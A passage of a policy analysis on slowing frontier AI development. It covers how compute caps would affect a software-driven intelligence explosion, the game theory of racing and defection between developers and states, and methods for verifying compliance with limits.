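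A cap on a project's total compute would also cover the experiments and the chips that run AI researchers. If the cap included chips that serve customers, the developer could move some of those to research. Suppose a developer uses a third of its chips for research and the rest for customers, and a cap halves its total. It could keep the same number of chips on research by cutting the number that serve customers by three-quarters. Such shifts can be quick. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

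A cap on the world's stock of chips is the hardest limit to agree on, and it would restrict everyone who uses AI. But it would also break a second feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could help sustain an acceleration even if the software loop was too weak to do so alone. They cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even if a cap stopped that growth, a software-driven explosion could still run on existing chips.

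### The feedback equation

A simple model shows what a cap does to the software loop. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given chip can do, and let *R* be the research input. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra research speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

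Once AI does the research, *R* depends on how many AI researchers the developer can run. That number is proportional to *S* × *K*, where *K* is the compute available to run them. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *K*^*a* × *S*^(*a* − *b*)

Progress accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*, because every improvement in software then raises the growth rate. If *a* is smaller, ideas get harder to find too quickly for the supply of AI researchers to make up for it, and growth slows. Eth and Davidson express the same condition with a single number, *r*, which equals *a*/*b* in this notation. *r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, and progress accelerates if it is above 1.

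The amount of compute does not affect whether *a* exceeds *b*, so a cap can delay this kind of explosion but cannot prevent it. Cutting *K* by some factor multiplies the time software takes to reach any given level by that factor to the power *a*. The table shows an example with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25, in which software's first doubling takes one month without a cap.

| Compute for AI researchers | Time multiplied by | First doubling | Ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
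|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1 | 1 month | 5.2 months |
| Cut to a half | 1.4 | 1.4 months | 7.3 months |
| Cut to a tenth | 3.2 | 3.2 months | 16 months |
| Cut to a hundredth | 10 | 10 months | 52 months |

Cutting computing power stretches the curve over a longer time but doesn't change its shape. In this example, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that, in theory, an unlimited number of them would take 6.3 months without a cap and 20 months with a tenfold cut. The tenfold cut therefore delays any level of AI by less than 14 months. Physical limits would eventually end the real process, but nobody knows how far off they are.

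The delay also depends on how much AI researchers duplicate one another's work. With no duplication (*a* = 1), a tenfold cut would make everything take ten times as long. If most of their work were duplicated, the cut would cause little delay, because it would mostly remove researchers who were adding little.

Even without an explosion, a fixed stock of chips would allow considerable progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. They think this is roughly the recent yearly pace from hardware and software combined, but it would start from systems that could already do all AI research. If a government waited until that point to freeze the chip supply, it could be a year too late to stop progress.

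### If research needs experiments

The equation assumes that more AI researchers always mean more research. But they also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Economists represent this with a formula that combines two inputs, here experimental compute *E* and labour *L*, given equal weight:

*R* = (½*E*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The exponent *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. With *ρ* = −1, the formula becomes

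*R* = 2*EL* / (*E* + *L*)

If both inputs start at 1, research input is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.8, a hundred times as much to 1.98, and an unlimited amount to 2. The AI researchers are left waiting for chips to run their experiments on. Since research input cannot rise above 2 but ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows and there is no explosion.

A cap on experimental compute is then much more effective. It lowers the limit on research in proportion, so a tenfold cut reduces the limit from 2 to 0.2, and no amount of AI labour can make up the difference. The delay also keeps growing as software improves, whereas in the earlier example it could not exceed 14 months.

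This result depends heavily on the exponent. With *ρ* = −0.5, unlimited labour could multiply research input by 4, and with *ρ* = −0.1 by about 1,000. In the second case, experiments would still eventually be a bottleneck, but AI might advance a very long way first.

Eth and Davidson see several ways around the computing bottleneck. Better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also work on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts and tools. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

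On the other hand, an experiment may have to be close to the size of the best current models to be worth running. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms would not let a developer run more of these experiments, because the algorithms would make compute go equally further in experiments and in the main training run.

If that is right, a cap on single training runs could backfire. A developer whose research compute is nine times that of its largest run can run nine full-size experiments. If the law cut the maximum run to a third of that size without reducing total compute, the developer could run 27 experiments at the new maximum size. Progress might speed up until the limit on the final model began to matter.

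### Estimates of the loop's strength

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in various fields with how fast the research effort had grown. Their estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for a class of logic problems. They settled on roughly 1 to 4 for AI as a whole, after allowing for kinds of progress that such measurements miss.

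These figures come from years when compute was also growing, so some of the gains may have come from the extra chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. This adjustment, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, moves the range from mostly above the dividing line to both sides of it. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that hardware stays constant once AI can do all AI research and that society does nothing to slow it down.

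Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether labour can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is high if companies use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. In the second case, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. An exponent of −1 in the formula above corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

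Their first model, which counts raw compute, gave an elasticity of 2.58. The second, which counts experiments near the size of the best models, gave −0.10. Elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The first model therefore suggests that a cap would only delay an explosion, while the second suggests that there would be no software-driven explosion at all.

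Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that it was nine times as large. The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second model because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed. The first model has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the result, when it should have made no difference if the model were correct.

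Cunningham and colleagues instead asked how much each gain in capability would have to help research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and found that each extra point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. The index had risen by 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, and the company's engineers reported working up to four times as fast. That comes to about 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent needed, and the true figure is probably lower because the engineers probably overestimated their speedup.

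On these figures, the loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs. That is much closer to the threshold than Naam estimates, since he thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Nine per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. They published in September, before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

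The newest estimate is by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that two things must improve fast enough together. AI must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks only people can do will hold back progress. It must also get more research out of each chip, or the same chips will be spread over more tasks.

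Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07, where anything above 1 is enough, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The returns on capability are higher, at 3.45. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. He cautions that the data are too weak to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Neither condition depends on the amount of compute, so a cap would only delay an explosion in this model too. But the model also leaves out experiments, the bottleneck that would make a cap most effective.

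### Algorithms that need large training runs

Better software might also depend on compute in another way. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *T*, so a tenfold better algorithm makes up for a tenfold smaller run. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

In this case, better algorithms help only if the training run is large enough to use them. A cap of *T* on the size of any single run would therefore keep capability from exceeding *T*², however good the algorithms became. Halving the cap would cut that maximum to a quarter.

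Some evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Tadepalli describes an experiment in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on the scale of training. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If runs were capped, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well at the permitted size.

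Which cap would work therefore depends on what limits progress:

| Cap | AI labour can replace experiments | Research needs near-full-size experiments | New algorithms need larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one training run | Weak, because better software makes up for smaller runs | Weak, and may allow more experiments | Strong |
| On a project's total compute | Delays an explosion without preventing it | Strong | Strong if it also keeps training runs small |
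| On the world's stock | Stops growth from extra chips, but not the software loop | Strong | Strong once developers have used the existing chips fully |

A cap on a project's total compute helps in every column, although it might gain only months in the first. To work, it must cover the chips that run AI researchers as well as those used for training. A cap on single runs is a poor choice by itself unless the third assumption is correct.

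### Falling thresholds and scattered chips

A fixed limit on the computing power used in a training run allows better models every year as software improves. To stop the best permitted model from improving, the government would have to lower the limit as fast as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of that rise, which range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. The table shows how a limit that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall if efficiency rose 3-fold a year (one of the estimates for pretraining) or 10-fold.

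| Years later | Efficiency rises 3-fold a year | Efficiency rises 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 10²⁰ |

A single H100 chip, performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could complete the five-year run in the middle column in 16 months, and the one in the right-hand column in little more than a day. By then the rule would apply to ordinary researchers and small businesses. The rule would fail sooner in an explosion. If software efficiency doubled every month, the limit would have to fall about 4,000-fold in the first year, so an annual review would be far too slow.

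Some developers may train models far more efficiently than average. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that the company matched a leading Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $500,000. By its account, the run took about half as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, which would put it below the size that the MIRI draft treaty prohibits. If the company's own figures are even roughly right, a regulator who based a limit on the efficiency of published models would set it much too high.

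A limit on perplexity would not need the same adjustment, because better pretraining improves a model's score however little compute it used. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to account for much of the recent acceleration.

A cap on the total compute for AI researchers would have to fall too, but more slowly. The feedback equation implies that *K* must shrink in proportion to *S*^(−(1 − 1/*r*)) to keep growth steady instead of explosive. The table shows how far the cap would have to fall as software improved 1,000-fold.

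| Returns to research (*r*) | Necessary cut in research compute |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | None |
| 1.07 | 1.6-fold |
| 1.5 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 32-fold |
| 4 | 178-fold |

If Tadepalli's central estimate is correct, a modest and gradual reduction would prevent runaway growth. If *r* is 4, the highest value Eth and Davidson think likely, a developer would have to give up almost all its research compute. In either case, progress would continue at the pace it had reached when the cap began to fall, so the pace would be slower if a government started earlier. Anyone who broke the rule could also use the idle chips, as with the compute that builds up during a pause.

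Developers could also try to evade a limit by spreading a training run over many sites. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one hidden cluster of 16 H100s two years. A hundred such clusters would finish it in about a week, or in ten weeks if sending data to one another slowed them by 90%. AI systems that do research are even easier to spread out, since each copy can work on its own problem and share only its results. A rule that applies only to large clusters would do little to limit these systems, and a cap on total compute would work only if inspectors could find the small clusters.

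### Limits on research itself

Because compute caps may fail when software improves quickly, some proposals would restrict the improvements directly. Tadepalli suggests that governments focus on efficiency, which was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of his simulations. At his central estimate, lowering the returns on efficiency by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion in the model, however fast capability improved. At the top of his range, the returns would have to fall by 60 per cent.

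Efficiency is much harder to inspect than chips, since a better training method may be a few lines of code that nobody outside the company has seen. It also makes AI cheaper for customers, so companies would resist the limit for commercial reasons. Tadepalli adds that estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. Before a government could cap efficiency, developers would have to measure it consistently and report the results. Eth and Davidson similarly propose that developers continually measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders.

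A broader ban on research into better training methods, like the one in the MIRI draft, would not require anyone to measure efficiency, though it would also stop some safety research, as Belrose warns. A narrower rule could limit only how much compute a developer may use to run AI researchers, leaving human researchers unrestricted. This would reduce *K* in the feedback equation without restricting what the developer sells. However, inspectors would need to know each job's purpose, because models may write code for customers and for their own successors on the same chips.

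## Why developers and states are tempted to defect

Defection means continuing to race, openly or in secret, while others slow down. A developer or state may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still benefit most if it alone keeps racing. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this temptation is strong enough to break an agreement.

### A two-player game

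Suppose two developers agree to slow down, and each then decides privately whether to comply. If both comply, they reach powerful AI carefully and at the same time, which is worth 3 to each. If only one races, it wins, which is worth 5, and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, worth 2.5 on average. But any racing has probability *p* of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

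If A expects B to comply, A gets 3 by complying and (1 − *p*) × 5 by racing. Racing gives A more when *p* is below 40 per cent. The table shows what A can expect above and below that threshold.

| Choices | A's payoff if *p* is 10 per cent | A's payoff if *p* is 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4.5 | 2 |
| Both race | 2.25 | 1 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |

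At 10 per cent, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2.25, although they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 per cent, each prefers to slow down if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Neither developer gains by breaking an agreement that it expects the other to keep, so the agreement depends on each trusting the other to keep it.

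The greater the danger, the less A needs to trust B before slowing down. If *p* is 50 per cent, A should slow down only if it is at least 71 per cent sure that B will too. If *p* is 60 per cent, A needs to be at least 50 per cent sure, and if *p* is 80 per cent, at least 20 per cent sure.

With these numbers, a disaster is no worse than losing the race. If a disaster is instead nine times as bad as winning is good, its value is −45, and racing against a developer that has slowed down is the better choice only while *p* is below 4 per cent.

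### What each side believes about the danger

Nobody knows *p*, so each developer acts on its own estimate. Suppose A puts it at 60 per cent and B at 10 per cent. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because it expects 1 from racing and 0 from slowing down, so the less worried developer determines the outcome for both. Two worried developers can also race if each thinks the other is unworried.

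An online forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a similar game to answer the writer Hunter Ash, who claims that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. In the post's game, building superintelligence alone is better than nobody building it if the chance of disaster is below *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a disaster. This threshold is 50 per cent if *W* and *D* are equal, 10 per cent if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1 per cent if *D* is 99 times *W*. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more.

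A commenter replied that decision-makers may see a larger prize than their countries do, since superintelligence might save them from dying of old age. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that it could bring lasting economic and military dominance. If so, *W* rises along with their estimate of the danger, so greater alarm may not make an agreement more stable.

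Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they conclude that a state that puts survival first should prefer mutual restraint. If the assumption is true, they argue, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy.

Even so, fear of disaster gives a state no reason to hold back if it expects its rival to race anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back its nuclear weapons makes nuclear war less likely, so the more destructive that war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the paper's model of the AI race, the rival carries on regardless, so waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe, and the severity of the catastrophe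 does not affect the state's decision. The same is true in the simple game, where A does better by racing if B races. Fear gives states a reason to slow down only when each thinks its own restraint will lead the other to hold back too.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

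If a team succeeds, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case has *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than another team's win. But a disaster also becomes more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

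*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead. Where *Δ* is the gap in capability between the top two teams,

*s* = *Δ* / *e*

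again up to a maximum of 1. The leader can afford only the precautions that its lead allows. The table gives the chance of a disaster when *μ* is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
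| 5 | 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

The percentages are useful for their pattern, not as forecasts. Adding teams raises the risk in every column, which is one argument for merging projects. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because only weak teams take risks and they are then unlikely to win. Lower enmity always reduces the risk.

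Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that teams are safest when they know least about where they stand in the race. A team that discovers a close competitor has a reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know its position has to choose a safety level that suits its average position. This is a problem for proposals that ask developers to publish measurements of their progress, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

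Emery-Xu, Park and Trager revise this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. They also show that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Publishing progress may therefore be safe when the leader is well ahead and dangerous when it isn't.

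### Leaders, laggards and the end of the game

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. *C* is the harm from the catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

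Under their formulas, if the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Each state still has to trust the other to pause until *C* reaches about 8.9, and above that each would pause even if the other raced.

When one side is ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both sides made the same choice. It would pause whatever the laggard did once *C* exceeded about 1, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard would join the pause only if *C* exceeded about 3.7, so Subversion occurs between those two values.

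The paper argues that a stable pause is becoming more likely, citing polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This is the weaker part of the paper, since the Trump administration has moved the other way. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

Some experimental evidence suggests that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain their choices. The participants were not running companies or countries, so the results may not apply to real developers and states.

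When competitors deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can normally keep them from cheating. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that AGI would end the game, so nobody could retaliate afterward. They study two countries that earn some income from AI in every round until one builds AGI.

Suppose that racing to AGI is worth 2 units more to a country than being careful, after subtracting the shared risk, and that each country picks one strategy and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, being careful is the better choice only if it earns at least 0.22 units more than racing in each round before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 2 units more. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI still seems distant. In practice,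 being careful may earn less than racing, because the company with the best model attracts the most customers, which strengthens the temptation to race.

### The race in late 2026

The leads that matter in these models are short. Amodei estimates that the top American companies are a few months apart and rarely lead China by more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic describes the American lead in computing power as substantial but considers the contest over the intelligence of AI models closer. Both assessments come from a participant in the race that wants tighter export controls.

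The formula *s* = *Δ*/*e* gives a rough estimate of how much a short lead reduces precautions. If abandoning all precautions would save a developer 12 months, a leader 3 months ahead of a competitor it hates would take only a quarter of the possible precautions, while one 9 months ahead would take three-quarters. Real safety work does not trade off against time so neatly, and some of it, such as better security, also protects the lead.

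Money adds to the pressure. Martin says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and that the stock market discourages them from slowing down. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay. Investment in AI may reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown could affect the whole economy. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's flotation, which would postpone some of this pressure. Anthropic has since gone public. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that it repeatedly warned investors beforehand that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

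Many people in the industry say they would slow down if others did. In July, OpenAI said that AI might one day speed up research so much that the world would need to pace its progress, according to Business Standard. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and will at some point face problems that need more time.

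Such statements are weak evidence of how a company would behave. Each player in both games prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race, so a company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say the same thing. It matters more whether the company would still race if it knew its competitors had stopped. Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else, which counts slightly in its favour. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor does, which is how a company would act if it were willing to be careful only when others are.

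Trust between the United States and China is lower still. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered the September appeals by saying that "malicious competition" served no one's interests. If Beijing regards pacing as a Cold War tactic to preserve an American lead, it has no reason to expect the United States to match its restraint.

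*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might tolerate even a double-digit chance of losing control if they found falling behind unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race, so a government that considers only how much faster it would move overestimates what it gains.

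### A law for all, and the antitrust obstacle

A binding law could change the payoffs by punishing defection. In the simple game with a 10 per cent risk, racing alone is worth 1.5 more than complying. A penalty of 1.5 would cancel this advantage if regulators caught every offender, but it would have to be 3 if they caught only half. The penalty needed therefore depends on how well outsiders can detect cheating.

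Congress has not passed such a law. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside his own company. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders support a bill, though the White House may not.

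American companies could agree among themselves to slow down without a law requiring it, but antitrust law makes this difficult. Agreements between competitors to hold back products are highly suspect under antitrust law because cartels use them to raise prices. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could look like a cartel agreement, whatever its purpose. The law also discourages competitors from exchanging confidential plans, which each side in an assurance game needs to see before it can trust the other.

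Existing law probably leaves some room for cooperation. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) treat antitrust risk as something companies can reduce. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour is easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. But a slowdown has to change the release date or the start of the next training run.

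Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for one "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption broad enough to permit a slowdown could also let the leading companies divide the market or shut out newcomers. A legal duty to slow down would avoid much of this problem, since each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors.

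### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

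The accord could make the companies trust one another more if the auditors are independent and report what they find, but it does little to change the payoffs. A company that withdrew would face embarrassment but no fine, and press accounts of the accord mention no limit on how fast the signatories may advance. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company withdrawing would be enough to endanger the public. The voluntary agreement in the simple game has the same weakness, since one unworried player is enough to restart the race.

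### Export controls and shared rewards

Amodei wants export controls as a way to let the US slow down without falling behind China. They would do this by lengthening the US lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

The models give this strategy mixed support. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a longer lead makes the leader safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing to join. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, finds that a laggard with low capability will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Controls that keep China far behind might therefore work without its cooperation, while controls that leave it a few months behind could encourage it to take risks.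 Neither approach would reduce competition between American companies.

Making it less bad to lose would give the laggard a reason to cooperate. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, that threshold falls to about 0.8 times. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines one way for companies to reduce what the loser gives up, in which each promises in advance to share extremely large profits.

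*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact between states in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, because either side can stop cooperating if the other cheats. But when the rewards of dominance are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. It would also be hard to combine with export controls, since the United States would be withholding technology and offering it at the same time.

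### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher way to change the incentives. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain AI strong enough to dominate it, and that each can stop the other by sabotage. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, and build data centres away from cities.

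In the simple game with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the racer expects a one-in-three chance that sabotage will end its project. The threat can deter a racer without being certain to work, and without trust between the two sides, but each side must be able to see what the other is doing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that companies develop AI inside commercial clouds, where rivals would find it extremely difficult to monitor or respond to the work. Nuclear programmes are easier to identify.

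Timing is another difficulty. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that whoever gets AGI first, if it is aligned with its owner, will dominate everyone else completely, so rivals could not retaliate afterward. Saboteurs would have to act before the rival succeeded, using uncertain intelligence about how close it was. They might wait until their threat was empty, or act too soon and start a war over a project that was never going to succeed.

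A fast, software-driven explosion would make both problems worse. The decisive work might take only months and could run on many scattered chips, with no single large training run to attack. Sabotage is more credible against slow projects that depend on a few very large data centres. Inspectors could also monitor those projects most easily under a treaty.

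## How compliance could be checked

Verification means that outsiders check whether a party is keeping to a limit it has accepted. Without it, neither penalties nor threats of sabotage will deter a developer or state that expects its cheating to go undetected. The difficulty of verification depends on what the limit restricts.

| Limit | What an inspector has to see | How a cheat could hide it |
|---|---|---|
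| On one training run | Which chips worked on the run, and for how long | Split the run into parts that look unrelated |
| On a project's total compute | Every chip the project uses, including rented ones | Use undeclared chips |
| On using a new model to build another | When training ended, and what staff and agents then used the model for | Label the work as safety research |
| On research itself | What people and models are trying to find out | Work in small groups on few chips |

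*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes locating chips from checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Inspectors need to do both, because even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not detect a training run at an undeclared one.

### Finding the chips

A register could record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip from the factory onwards. Inspectors would visit data centres and check serial numbers against the register to find missing chips. This is one of the least intrusive methods, since it reveals little except how much computing power each owner has. But it does not show what the chips are used for, and it misses smuggled chips and those sold before the register began. Governments have records of some exports, but no international register exists.

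Chips could also help confirm their own location. A server at a known place sends a coded message and times the chip's answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. Regular checks could reveal a chip's move to a distant country, but not to a nearby building, and an offline chip cannot answer. Nvidia has developed optional software for this purpose. According to thezvi, Amodei supports the Chip Security bill, which, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips.

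Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. If each H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. Satellites can pick out the substation and cooling equipment. But 100 chips need only 140 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use, and a cluster could also be hidden inside an ordinary data centre. Governments and researchers already study satellite images and electricity records without the owner's consent. An on-site inspection could establish what a building contains, but might expose the owner's secrets. Nuclear inspectors routinely make such visits, but no international agreement yet provides for them in AI.

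### Checking what the chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI. Some use features inside AI chips, some use devices outside them, and others rely on people.

One method is to record the traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. Taps on the network cables could therefore reveal an undeclared run, and power sensors could provide a cross-check. Taps and sensors would expose some information about how a company works, but less than a copy of its code would. They would be of little use against AI research agents, because each copy of an agent can work alone.

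Inspectors could also re-run part of a declared workload. The developer would give them its code, its data and snapshots of the model saved during training. They would start from one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the following snapshot. If the developer falsified a share *f* of the stretches and inspectors repeated *k* of them at random, their chance of catching it would be

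1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

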